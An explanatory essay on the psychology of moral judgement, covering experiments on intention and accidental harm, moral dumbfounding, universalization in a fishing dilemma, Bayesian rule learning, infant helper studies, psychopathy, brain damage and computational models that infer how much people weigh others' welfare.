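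Cushman explains this by two mental processes. In one, people start with a harm and look for whoever caused it, while in the other they start with an act and consider what the agent believed and wanted. When a different piece of metal burns the partner, the first process clears Jenny because she did not cause the burn. When no one is burned, that process has no harm to start with, so people judge Jenny by her bad intention. Cushman also cites a 2007 brain-imaging study he co-wrote with Young and others, which found signs of mental conflict only when people judged accidental harm. The two processes would disagree in such cases because the agent caused the harm but did not intend it.

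Observers may also infer from a bad result that someone was careless. Kupfer and colleagues describe research by Kneer and Machery, who found that people attribute more negligence to an agent when the harm is severe. If so, participants in these experiments may have thought the agent was partly to blame for some of the accidents. But Kneer and Machery also found that people recommend harsher punishment for severe harms even after allowing for how negligent they think the agent was.

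Kupfer and colleagues suggest that punishing people for unintended harm can be useful. If intentions are hard to discover, punishing every harm may deter people with less effort than investigating each one. Some laws rest on the same reasoning. Many places once excused owners the first time their dog bit someone, because they had no reason to think it dangerous, but now hold them liable for the first bite too. Outcome theorists may welcome this explanation, though someone who punishes an accident need not be thinking about deterrence. The tendency to punish accidents could also have spread because of its good effects without anyone assessing them. That would not support even the claim that people acquired the tendency by assessing outcomes.

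The weight that people give to intention varies between societies. Kupfer and colleagues report that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies. People in all ten communities varied their approach with the situation, so the study does not show that only some societies care about intentions.

Intentions and causes also help explain why people judge killing worse than letting die, and killing as a means worse than killing as a side effect, even when the same number of people die. Cushman and Young (2011) found that both distinctions affect non-moral judgements too. People more readily see an action than an omission as the cause of a result, and this seems to account for most of the difference in moral judgement. The distinction between means and side effects seems to affect moral judgement by changing what people think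 the agent intended. If this is right, these judgements can depart from outcomes without a specifically moral faculty.

*Early ethics* (2026), a study relevant to universal moral grammar, reports that Mexican preschool children did not distinguish means from side effects, although their mothers did. The distinction could still be innate and develop later, as some physical traits do, but its absence in these children removes one reason to think it is innate.

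### Harmless acts that people condemn

Suppose an adult brother and sister sleep together once. Both want to, no child can result, and no one will ever find out. Many people would still say it was wrong. When people hold to this judgement but cannot give a reason for it, psychologists call this *moral dumbfounding*, a term best known from Haidt's work. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021), it typically happens with harmless taboos, such as consensual incest or eating the flesh of someone already dead. People are often surprised that they cannot find a reason.

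An outcome theorist can reply that people who read the story may not believe the incest was harmless. A reader who has long thought that incest ruins families may still think so after reading a psychologist's statement that this case did no harm. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people often justify the ban on incest by the harm it might do to a child, the family or the siblings. They take this as evidence that moral justifications are more considered than early studies of dumbfounding suggested.

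Participants do doubt what experimenters tell them about harm, even when no taboo is involved. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told people that a few fishermen could use a powerful new hook without affecting the number of fish. But 14.6 per cent of those who rated the outcomes thought things would get worse if just one man used it. Anyone who called his act wrong for that reason would be judging it by its expected outcome, even though that expectation contradicted the story.

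But people may also imagine harm because they already condemn the act. Kupfer and colleagues describe two findings in which moral attitudes seem to change how people see the facts. In Alicke's study, participants thought a driver who caused an accident while speeding home was more reckless or selfish if he was rushing to hide cocaine than if he was rushing to hide an anniversary present. In Knobe's studies, people said that a business had intentionally harmed the environment when the harm was a side effect, but they did not call a helpful side effect intentional. Someone who feels that incest is wrong might likewise find harm in it. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to find people who really accept that the act is harmless and see whether they still condemn it.

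McHugh and colleagues think that ordinary learning can explain why some people judge an act wrong without being able to say why. On their account, people judge acts by sorting them into categories, much as a frequent traveller learns what belongs in a suitcase. Each time someone treats an act as wrong, that judgement becomes easier to make again. With most wrongs, people also hear arguments and learn some reasons. But they rarely discuss taboos, so although they get plenty of practice in calling incest wrong, they get almost none in explaining why. McHugh and colleagues mention a committee of the Scottish Parliament that rejected a petition to legalise incest without discussing it.

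People can also be dumbfounded outside morality. In one study, participants easily decided whether an imaginary creature was a cat but struggled to explain why. Dumbfounding is therefore poor evidence for a moral sense. It is also poor evidence for outcome assessment, since a child could learn to call incest wrong from the way adults grimace and change the subject. An outcome theorist could suggest that the adults, or their ancestors, first condemned incest because of the harm it did, but that would explain how the condemnation began rather than how the child makes the judgement.

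### Moral foundations and perceived harm

Haidt and his colleagues explain verdicts about harmless taboos with *moral foundations theory*, which traces moral judgement to several innate foundations, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this theory, people can condemn the brother and sister for impurity without thinking that they have harmed anyone. Schein and Gray argue instead that perceived harm underlies all moral judgement, so anyone who condemns the siblings must see a victim of some kind. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes the dispute as unresolved, but points out that most of people's everyday moral experiences involve harm.

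Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by comparing how much intention matters in judgements of harm and of purity. If both kinds of judgement come from perceived harm, intention should matter about equally to both. Young and Saxe (2011) note that people generally forgive a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his partner. They found that innocent intentions excuse people less for impure acts, such as incest between siblings who do not know they are related. Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, found the same result in a preregistered study of 400 participants. They call the difference arguably some of the strongest experimental evidence for separate moral systems.

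Kupfer and colleagues are not convinced. They cite newer studies in which participants received equally clear information about intention for both kinds of offence, and intention mattered equally for both. One of these studies took place in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. Kupfer worked on two of the three studies, so he is a party to the dispute. But the criticism is serious, because a replication that follows the original design can show that a result is reliable while repeating any unfairness in the comparison.

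Kupfer and colleagues also think that the earlier researchers confused disgust with moral judgement. Someone who sees a stabbing will be horrified even if it was an accident, but will judge the stabber very differently if it was deliberate. Unintended incest may be as disgusting as intended incest without seeming as wrong.

Even if Schein and Gray are right, their theory supports outcome theorists less than it may appear to. If people perceive harm because they have already condemned an act, the perception does not produce the verdict. The theory also becomes hard to test if any imagined damage to a family, a society or a soul counts as harm, a problem similar to one with Hutcheson's theory. McHugh and colleagues object to the search for a single essence of morality because they think people's moral categories change with the situation.

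Research on harm both supports and complicates outcome theories. Yu and colleagues describe further results from Crockett's experiments with money and electric shocks. When participants judged other people's choices to profit from shocking someone, they assigned more blame for more shocks and less blame for larger profits, as we would expect if they were weighing good outcomes against bad ones.

In brain scans, the more strongly participants preferred sparing a stranger to sparing themselves, the less an area involved in valuing rewards responded to money earned by shocking the stranger. Brain responses to the stranger's pain did not predict this preference. These participants seem to have valued the money less rather than given the pain more weight. If people value profit less because they got it by hurting someone, their estimate of how good an outcome is may already include a moral attitude.

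### What if everybody did that?

Many people feel obliged to vote, although a single vote almost never decides a national election. Not voting is often legal and rarely shocks anyone. Levine and colleagues suggest that people explain the duty by asking what would happen if nobody voted. They call this way of judging *universalization*. They tested it with *threshold problems*, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but everybody if many do.

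In their main story, John is one of 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let him catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use the hook, the fish will be fine, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John asks the others about the hook. In one version, none of them wants it. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to, because they are worried about the fish. Either way, John knows that nobody else will use it, so his own use has the same expected outcome in both versions.

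In the version where nobody else wanted the hook, 76 per cent of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it, compared with only 44 per cent in the version where everybody else wanted it.

Levine and colleagues proposed a formula for the probability that someone will find the act acceptable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to. U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did, and U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. τ controls how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgement, and β allows for a general tendency to permit or forbid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that U(0) is 0, τ is 0.2 and β is −1. If so few people want the hook that the lake would be unharmed, U(n) is also 0, and P is about 73 per cent. If enough people want it to ruin the lake, U(n) might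 be −10, and P falls to about 27 per cent. The formula does not include the number of people who will actually use the hook.

Participants might instead have inferred a rule against the hook because everyone else avoided it. In a further experiment, the other fishermen always refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional methods, without knowing of any danger to the fish. When widespread use would have wiped out the fish, 51 per cent of participants thought that John could use the hook, compared with 93 per cent when it would have done no damage. The other fishermen behaved the same way in both cases, so their behaviour cannot explain the difference.

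Most people did not universalize consistently. In an experiment that varied how many people wanted the hook, 55 per cent of participants always allowed John to use it and 18 per cent never did. Only the remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly near the point at which the fish would begin to suffer. Levine and colleagues had already excluded half of their 700 recruits for failing questions about the story. Children between four and eleven showed a similar but weak pattern. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the direction universalization predicts and 11 in the opposite direction.

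Universalization is an unusual kind of outcome assessment. People who universalize compare how well everyone would do in two imagined situations, and they seem to care about more than the agent's own interests. In one version of the story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil. If everybody used it, the fishermen would lose their fish, but John would lose nothing. Participants still thought it less acceptable for him to use the oil when the fishermen wanted to use it too.

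But people who universalize are not weighing the good and harm of John's own act, because they know that he will do no harm. The experiments therefore count against the view that people always judge an act by its expected outcomes. They fit Mill's suggestion that an act can be wrong because it is of a kind that would do harm if people generally did it. They do not explain why John should care about a disaster that he knows will not happen.

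One answer is that morality depends on what people could agree to. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) groups universalization with other kinds of reasoning about agreement and presents them as an alternative to judging by rules or consequences. John's neighbours would not agree to let everyone use the hook, since that would ruin the lake, and he cannot easily justify a rule that lets only him use it. Levine and colleagues leave open whether people add up everyone's welfare or imagine such a bargain.

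People may instead think John is taking advantage of his neighbours. If they all want the hook, he can enjoy his extra fish only because they hold back. This is also true when they hold back out of loyalty to tradition, provided widespread use would ruin the lake. If widespread use would do no damage, he doesn't depend on their restraint. The experiments therefore do not clearly separate universalization from a dislike of free-riding. When Levine and colleagues asked participants which explanations of John's wrongdoing were convincing, 86 per cent accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", and 56 per cent accepted that it was unfair.

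Like Mill's suggestion, universalization gives no definite verdict on the secret loan, because the answer depends on how narrowly one describes what the borrower is doing. Levine and colleagues recognise this problem and ask why people universalize "everybody may use the hook" and not "everybody named John may use the hook".

### Learning rules from other people's verdicts

Someone who has decided that John should not use the hook can remember this as a rule and apply it later without imagining any outcomes. People can also learn rules from what others condemn. Fu (2023) reports in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* that Nichols once explained moral rules by an aversion to suffering but has more recently argued that people acquire them by general rational learning. His account is *Bayesian*, meaning that a learner considers several possible rules and becomes more confident in those that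 make the verdicts she has observed more likely.

Suppose a girl is working out what her teacher forbids in the school library. A pupil might do four things: tear a book, scribble in one, ignore a torn book or ignore a scribbled one. A narrow rule, "don't damage the books", forbids the first two. A broad rule, "make sure the books stay in good condition", forbids all four. The girl sees the teacher tell off three pupils, two for tearing books and one for scribbling. All three examples fit both rules.

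They are nevertheless much better evidence for the narrow rule. If the teacher is equally likely to tell off a pupil for anything her rule forbids, each example has a probability of 1/2 under the narrow rule and 1/4 under the broad one. For all three together:

- Narrow rule: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- Broad rule: 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the teacher's rule were the broad one, she would probably have told somebody off for ignoring a damaged book.

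The girl has learned a rule about what pupils may do, and she learned it without considering what happens to the books. A person could learn in a similar way that killing is worse than letting die, if she often hears people condemn killers but seldom hears them condemn those who fail to save a life. This weakens the argument that children must have an innate moral grammar because their experience fits too many rules. A child can also use what adults do not condemn as evidence to choose between rules that fit every example.

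How strongly the girl favours the narrow rule after the three examples depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had thought the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one, she would now favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. If she then saw the teacher tell off a pupil for ignoring a torn book, she would have to give up the narrow rule completely.

The girl also needs to know how the examples arose. Teachers more easily notice a pupil who tears a book than one who walks past a damaged book. Suppose a teacher has the broad rule, but nine in ten of her reprimands would still be for damaging books because she catches that more often. The three examples then favour the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1. If the girl overlooked this, she would be far too confident that ignoring a damaged book was allowed.

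Fu agrees with Nichols that people learn moral rules by general learning, but denies that this learning is Bayesian. The calculation shows what a learner could reasonably conclude from a few verdicts, but not that children reason this way. It also assumes that the girl has thought of both rules, and does not explain why she would come to disapprove of pupils who break them rather than just know what annoys her teacher.

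An outcome theorist can still ask why the teacher objects to torn books. If she only wants to keep them readable, the rule comes from a concern for outcomes, as Hume thought honesty did, although the girl never considers outcomes herself.

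## What infants and people with impaired emotion show

The girl in the school library could learn from her teacher's reprimands only because she could already tell that the teacher was displeased, and because she minded, or at least cared what happened to pupils who annoyed the teacher. Infants have had only a few months to learn, so any moral response they show early on may be part of what moral learning starts from. If people with impaired emotions still judge acts right and wrong, then moral judgement does not depend on the feelings they lack.

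### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants of six and ten months a character trying and failing to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a helper pushed the climber up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. Once the infants had taken in the events, the researchers offered them both characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper (Medical Xpress, 2007).

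If the older infants had reached at random, 14 or more of them would have picked the helper in about one of every 480 such experiments. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation of this experiment taken alone. But striking results from small samples are more likely to be published than dull ones, and infants may reach for a character for reasons unrelated to helping.

The researchers tested some of those reasons. A second experiment ruled out the possibility that infants simply liked the direction the figures moved. In a third, infants of both ages preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer. Scarf and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2012 that the infants' choices reflected perceptual preferences rather than an evaluation of anyone's conduct.

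Researchers at many laboratories have since jointly repeated the experiment on a large scale, comparing a social condition with a nonsocial one (*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*, 2025). Anyone citing the 2007 counts should also consult that larger study. It is safer to treat the preference as unproven and ask what it would show if it were real.

### What a preference for helpers would show

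Some psychologists conclude much more from infant research than that infants like helpers. *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* uses this research to support the idea of an innate moral core that would stay essentially intact throughout life and limit how later experience could shape a person's morality.

Hamlin and colleagues were more careful, claiming only that the infants' evaluations had one crucial component of real moral judgements, in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman. The infants were judging as unaffected third parties, since neither character had done anything to them. This fits Hutcheson's view that people approve of a generous act even when they get nothing from it.

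But an infant who has gained nothing so far may still expect to gain something, and so might reach for the helper only because it seems the more promising companion. Similarly, a diner who sees a waiter spill soup on another customer may ask for a different table without thinking that the waiter has done wrong. Hamlin and colleagues point out that all social animals benefit from recognising which individuals may help or harm them. The experiment with the neutral character does not rule out this explanation, because a neutral character is a less promising companion than a helper and a more promising one than a hinderer.

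The infants might also have shared the climber's frustration and come to dislike whoever was there when it happened. That would be sympathy in Hume's sense plus simple learning, neither of which is specifically moral.

Infants seem to use what they understand about goals. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports four experiments in which a child had to work out what a character in need of help was trying to do. Infants and toddlers evaluated two helpers differently, in ways that matched their developing grasp of means and ends. This makes it less likely that they merely prefer certain movements. It does not favour a moral sense over a forecast of outcomes, because a child needs to understand goals for either.

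Hutcheson's argument about bribes suggests a better test, which would change only how the infant herself benefits. Before she watches the scene on the hill, an experimenter could let her play with both characters. The one that will later hinder the climber would share its toys with her, and the one that will later help would take hers away. If she still preferred the helper, what she expects to gain would be a poor explanation. The test would be imperfect because she might also take the scene on the hill as evidence of how each character will treat her.

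Even a disinterested preference might fall short of moral judgement. Prinz thinks that a moral attitude to an action requires at least a readiness to blame others for it and to feel guilt or shame for doing it oneself. Someone may feel disgust when a friend accidentally cuts her finger open, but would not feel guilty about having the same accident. An infant who reaches for a puppet shows neither blame nor guilt. Prinz's condition belongs to a theory that ties moral judgement to emotion, so intuitionists need not accept it. But they too would want some sign that the infant thinks the hinderer *ought* to have acted differently.

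Railton thought that general learning extends infants' early concern for others. A preference for helpers would fit his theory as well as it fits Hutcheson's, so the infant studies could not show which theory is right, even if every laboratory got the same result.

### The test with moral and conventional rules

Older children can answer questions, so researchers can ask them directly about rules. The standard test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel and concerns the distinction between moral and conventional rules that Dwyer and Prinz disagreed about. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, describes the typical answers, which look like this:

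| Question | Hitting another child | Talking in class |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | More serious | Less serious |
| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Could another school have a different rule? | No | Yes |

Researchers who study impaired emotion have used the test to check whether an adult understands morality at all. If someone says hitting would be fine if the teacher allowed it, the researchers infer that he sees the rule against it as just another regulation.

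### Psychopathy

The psychologist James Blair gave the test to psychopaths in 1995. People with psychopathy have little empathy or guilt, and many behave very badly. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Blair's participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals, legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. He told them stories about moral and conventional offences, and asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was and whether it would be all right if an authority allowed it. The comparison group distinguished the two kinds of offence on all three questions, but the psychopaths did not distinguish them significantly on any.

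Blair's result is often explained by psychopaths' lack of empathy. *Psychopaths and blame* describes this explanation, in which other people recognise a victim's suffering as a reason not to hurt him, whatever the authorities say. Psychopaths don't share the suffering, so they don't see the reason. Prinz draws the stronger conclusion that psychopaths cannot form moral judgements because they lack the necessary emotions. He takes this to be the prevailing view, and cites the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote in 1941 that psychopaths "say the words, but they cannot understand" when they talk about morality.

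Eggers doubts this for several reasons. Blair and colleagues ran a second study in the same year, in which psychopaths did rate moral offences as significantly more serious than conventional ones, so at least part of the original deficit did not reappear. They still failed to distinguish the two kinds of offence on permissibility and authority.

The psychopaths' mistakes were also unexpected, because they tended to say that conventional offences would be wrong even if the teacher permitted them. If they regarded morality as mere convention, they should have said instead that hitting is fine with the teacher's permission. Eggers takes this as evidence against the idea that they deny moral rules their special authority. But a patient in a secure hospital has good reason to seem respectable, and if he cannot tell which rules are the moral ones, his safest course is to condemn everything. The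 answers could therefore reflect confusion and caution rather than sincere belief, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Eggers's most interesting objection is to the test itself. When an ordinary participant says that hitting someone is more serious than interrupting him, she seems to be comparing the two acts morally, which is already a moral judgement. If so, the psychopath's answer to the same question should also count as one, even if it is wrong or unusual. A researcher who discounts it must assume that psychopaths make no real moral judgements, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

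This objection is weaker if some answers are only learned by rote. A person who has never felt embarrassed can learn to list embarrassing situations, and a psychopath might learn to list wrongs in the same way. Researchers can test whether he accepts the standards he repeats by asking separately what he thinks and what he believes society thinks. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that did this with American volunteers who varied in psychopathic traits. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with more of these traits only misunderstood society's rules, their traits should have predicted both kinds of answer equally well. The results suggested that they differ from others partly in what they think society accepts and partly in their own standards.

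Studies of psychopathy using moral dilemmas have also had mixed results. Several found no evidence that psychopathy impairs judgements about harming victims in the standard dilemmas. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests this is because those dilemmas test abstract principles and do not single out judgements about causing distress. Its experiments, on volunteers from the general community, separated physical harm from emotional distress and found that psychopathic traits affected moral judgement. The explanation is reasonable, because a person might reason correctly about five deaths versus one without being troubled by anyone's fear. But it also implies that psychopathy leaves much moral reasoning intact.

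### Damage to the brain

Psychopaths may have lacked certain feelings all their lives. In other people, disease or injury damages emotion later, after they have learned right from wrong. One such disease, frontotemporal dementia, gradually destroys tissue in the front and sides of the brain. Mario Mendez and colleagues studied patients with it in 2005 and found that their verdicts differed from other people's, especially in "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, where the agent harms somebody directly. But Eggers points out that the researchers did not conclude that the patients could no longer make moral judgements.

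Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, can have a similar effect on behaviour. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators called the condition *acquired sociopathy*. Adults with this damage may start to flout ordinary social rules, though they still know them. For example, they might say that a borrower should repay her loan and then fail to repay their own. They are therefore poor evidence that people need intact emotions to make moral judgements.

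Brain damage in infancy seems to do more harm than damage in adulthood. Anderson and colleagues reported in 1999 on two patients injured before the relevant parts of the brain had matured. Both stole and were violent to people and property. They tended to evaluate social dilemmas from a purely egocentric point of view. Unlike patients injured as adults, they seemed not to have learned ordinary social and moral rules, or at least could not recall them when needed.

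Eggers regards this as what appears to be the strongest evidence that moral judgement needs emotion, because almost everyone agrees that moral judgement requires some impartiality. The contrast with adult patients also fits the distinction between origin and production. People might need certain emotions to learn moral rules but be able to apply the rules later without those emotions, just as a person who learned a language by ear can still write it after going deaf.

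However, two patients are too few to establish this. Such early injuries are extremely rare, and something else may have caused the patients' problems. They also struggled to plan several steps ahead, use the results of their actions to guide what they did next, and think through social situations. Someone who cannot learn from results will have trouble learning moral rules even if her feelings are normal. Eggers notes that the same evidence could support the claim that moral judgement requires certain *cognitive* abilities.

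### Whether emotion is necessary

Prinz and another philosopher, Hanno Sauer, use this evidence to argue that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. Their argument requires patients who make no moral judgements because they have lost the relevant emotions. Researchers have mostly found patients who behave badly or make unusual judgements. Bad behaviour is weak evidence, because many people do what they believe to be wrong. Unusual moral judgements are still moral judgements, as Hutcheson assumed when he imagined a man whose moral sense makes him approve of malice.

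Emotion might also be necessary for recognising harm, which rationalists can accept. A man who has never felt lonely may see nothing wrong in leaving his elderly mother by herself for weeks because he doesn't understand how she feels. If he did, he might condemn his own conduct. Eggers argues that any reasonable rationalist would expect people with severely impaired emotions to misapply rules about harm, since they find it hard to know what hurts.

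None of this shows that emotion is unnecessary. Patients with damaged emotions usually have some feelings left, and those injured as adults had normal feelings for years beforehand. To refute Prinz and Sauer, researchers would need someone who made sincere moral judgements without ever having had any of the relevant emotions. An origin theorist could accept that a brain-damaged adult judged perfectly well, because he would expect her to have learned to make moral judgements while she still had those emotions.

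### Whether emotion is sufficient

In its strong form, the claim that emotion is sufficient for moral judgement means that anyone who has certain feelings about an act must also judge it morally. In its weak form, it means that a change of feeling can alter a moral judgement that also has other causes.

Prinz supports the strong version with moral dumbfounding. He thinks that if someone condemns the brother and sister without any reason, her feeling must be enough for a moral judgement. But Haidt and his colleagues asked participants for a verdict and counted only what they said. They did not check whether anyone had felt disgust before the question without yet making a moral judgement. Eggers also doubts that participants had run out of reasons. When one worried about deformed children, the interviewer pointed out that the couple had used two forms of contraception. The participant answered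 that "the safest sex is abstinence", which suggests that the worry had not gone away. Others may have stuck to their verdicts because they felt tricked. Eggers suggests asking the same people again later, with a new experimenter, to find out how many still hold their verdicts.

Support for the weak version comes from experiments that induce a feeling unrelated to the act being judged. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they came across an ordinary word such as "often". Prinz reports that participants judged the characters in a story more harshly when it contained the word, and even condemned people whom a comparison group had described in positive terms. In other experiments, a disgusting drink or irritating music made moral judgements harsher. These effects may be unreliable. Eggers cites a 2015 review by Landy and Goodwin and a 2020 multi-laboratory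 replication of the drink experiment, which cast doubt on whether disgust systematically affects moral judgement.

If the effects are real, they show that emotions can *influence* moral judgements, which hardly any rationalist denies. Prinz and Sauer want to conclude that moral judgements *consist* of emotions, but Eggers argues that this would not follow even if emotions were necessary for moral judgements and could change them. If disgust causes a judgement, the two appear to be different things. Similarly, fear may make a passenger believe that her plane is likely to crash, but her belief is not itself a fear.

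The two halves of the argument also concern different emotions. Researchers usually explain psychopaths' supposed inability to make moral judgements by a lack of empathy, while the experiments with drinks and music induce disgust, anger or happiness. Even if people need one emotion to make moral judgements and another can sway those judgements, it does not follow that any single emotion does both. This is a particular problem for Prinz, who denies that moral judgement is closely tied to empathy.

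Prinz also argues, without relying on patients or experiments, that someone who is enraged by an action, and would feel guilty if she did it herself, thereby believes that it is wrong. This is plausible in most cases, but a woman brought up to think dancing sinful may later decide that it is harmless and still feel guilty when she dances and angry when her daughter does. It seems more natural to say that her feelings have outlasted her moral belief than that she still believes dancing is wrong.

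Eggers prefers to treat moral judgements as beliefs about which desires are justified. On such a view, people use their feelings as information about what it would be appropriate to feel or do. The evidence fits this view, but it also fits several theories that treat feelings as part of the judgement, and Eggers does not claim that the experiments prove him right.

### Telling three impairments apart

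If someone does fail to grasp that cruelty is wrong, the explanation may be a missing moral sense, a lack of empathy or a fault in learning. Each predicts a different pattern of results:

| Test | Missing moral sense | Missing empathy | Faulty learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a stranger in pain | Distress | Little distress | Distress |
| Learning to avoid a choice that loses money | Normal | Normal | Poor |
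| Judging cruelty that an authority permits | Sees nothing morally wrong | Condemns it only if taught a rule | Condemns it only if the rule was learned before the damage |
| Judging the secret loan | No disapproval | Can disapprove from a learned rule | Can disapprove if the rule was learned before the damage |

Hardly anybody suffers if the secret loan isn't repaid. A person without empathy should therefore find it easier to see that keeping the money is wrong than to see that cruelty is wrong, provided that she has learned from other people to keep agreements. A person without a moral sense should have trouble judging either. Hume's view complicates this, because he thought that people come to approve of honesty partly through sympathy with everyone who benefits from it. Someone who has lacked sympathy since birth might learn the rule about loans but never come to approve of it.

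The test with money is needed because missing empathy can look like faulty learning. A child who doesn't care when other children cry will not learn to dislike pushing from their tears, even though her ability to learn is normal. One prominent theory of psychopathy similarly holds that emotional deficits prevent people from learning to avoid what distresses others. A psychopath of this sort should learn normally when his mistakes cost him money. The two patients with early brain injuries probably would not, because they have difficulty using the results of their actions.

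The best evidence for a distinct moral sense would be a person who is upset by other people's pain and learns normally from rewards and penalties, yet sees cruelty as unpleasant but not wrong. None of the patients described above fits this description. That is only weak evidence against a moral sense, because researchers chose these patients for their antisocial behaviour, emotional deficits or brain damage, and were unlikely to come across such a person.

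Finding someone who shares others' pain but does not disapprove of cruelty would not quite settle the matter. On Hume's theory, a person also needs to consider a character from a common point of view, and she might be unable to do that. Researchers would therefore have to test whether she could set aside her own position in matters that are not moral, for example when predicting what a buyer who knows less than she does will pay for a used car. If she could, it would be hard for Hume's theory to explain what she lacked.

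## Machine models that compute judgements from welfare

Studies of patients have not found anyone who lacks only a moral sense, but researchers can build computer models without one. The designer specifies how well each person would fare under each option and how much weight each person's welfare receives, without labelling any act right or wrong. The model then computes which option is better. If the results match people's moral judgements, a moral sense may be unnecessary, unless the designer's specifications already rely on one.

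### Inferring a weight from a choice

Suppose Anna can divide some tokens between herself and Ben in two ways: "3 for me, 4 for you" or "5 for me, 0 for you". She prefers the first. If her utility is her own payoff plus w times Ben's, then:

3 + 4w > 5 + 0w

4w > 2

w > 0.5

She gives up 2 tokens to give Ben 4, so a token for him must be worth more than half a token to her. Another choice can set an upper limit on this value, w. If she prefers "6 for me, 0 for you" to "3 for me, 4 for you", then 6 > 3 + 4w, so w is below 0.75.

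Real people sometimes choose the option they value less, so a careful observer treats each choice only as evidence. Suppose he thinks that w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A standard formula for the probability that Anna picks "3 for me, 4 for you" is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(4w − 2))

This gives a probability of about 23 per cent if w is 0.2 and 77 per cent if it is 0.8. After seeing her make this choice once, he should be 77 per cent confident that w is 0.8, and after seeing it twice, 92 per cent. The calculation is not specific to morality, and he could use the same method to estimate how many apples Anna would trade for a pear.

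### Learning how to weigh people

A child needs to learn how to treat people she has never met, so it would not help her much to learn a separate weight for each person. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that she learns weights for kinds of relationship instead. In their model, Anna's utility is:

(1 − γ) × her own welfare + γ × (α₁ × one person's welfare + α₂ × another's + …)

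γ sets how much she cares about other people in general, and each α sets how much she cares about one of them. If Ben is the only other person and his α is 1, then w equals γ / (1 − γ), so her first choice implies that γ is above one third. The model is *recursive* because one person's utility can include another's. If Anna cares about Ben and he cares about his sister, an extended version lets the sister's welfare count a little for Anna too.

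Each α depends on six weights, one each for oneself, kin, one's own group, people one exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody. Suppose Anna gives 0.3 to herself, 0.4 to kin, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to everybody. Her brother belongs to her group, so his α is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, while an outsider's is 0.1. An observer who has worked out these weights can predict how Anna will treat a cousin, even without having seen them together.

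Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. A learner watched up to 2,000 decisions, most of them made by her relatives and members of her group. Some people gave up welfare to help another, and others chose which of two people to help. The learner soon had good estimates of her own group's weights but remained unsure about the other group's. The simulation shows that the method can work, but the researchers did not test whether children use it.

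In the model, the learner also sets her own weights by moving them towards those of people she values, beginning with a caregiver. If the caregiver values the whole group, the learner comes to value its members too, and then moves a little towards their weights. This copying cannot explain how a society comes to value people whom nobody valued before.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain such changes by a pressure towards consistency. In their example, Huckleberry Finn has learned to give black people little weight, but he grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave. His feelings for Jim no longer fit his general weights, and he can reduce the mismatch by giving everybody more weight.

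In simulations, people started out caring mainly about kin and their own group. Broader concern predominated after three generations when a quarter of each generation became attached to somebody chosen at random, and after about ten when they formed attachments mostly to people they already met often. Without the pressure towards consistency, the weights they gave other people hardly changed.

But consistency does not by itself favour impartiality. When a simulated learner came to hate an outsider, the pressure for consistency narrowed her concern. She could also remove a mismatch by caring less about an outsider she loved or by treating him as an exception. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add that people may not notice any mismatch if they think others belong in a lower position. A slave owner might be fond of one slave and see nothing inconsistent in owning him.

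The model has trouble with the secret loan. In the figures used earlier to illustrate Bentham's procedure, the borrower and her two children each gain 8 if she keeps the money, and the miser loses 7. The borrower's guilt must be left out because it is already a moral response. For an onlooker who weighs all four people equally, keeping the money is better by 24 − 7 = 17. Repaying is better only if the miser counts for almost three and a half times as much as each member of the family.

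In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from a person's utility when an act breaks a rule she cares about. A penalty of more than 17 would make the onlooker favour repaying, but nothing in the welfare figures explains why it should be so large. Because the model is recursive, someone who cares about the miser would also come to care about the rules he cares about. This could explain how an objection to defaulting spreads, but not how anybody first came to object.

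### Telling spite from competition

Anna may have chosen "3 for me, 4 for you" because she cares about Ben, or only because she dislikes being far ahead of him. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis studied how people infer one another's motives from choices like hers, in which one player picks between two fixed splits and the other has no say.

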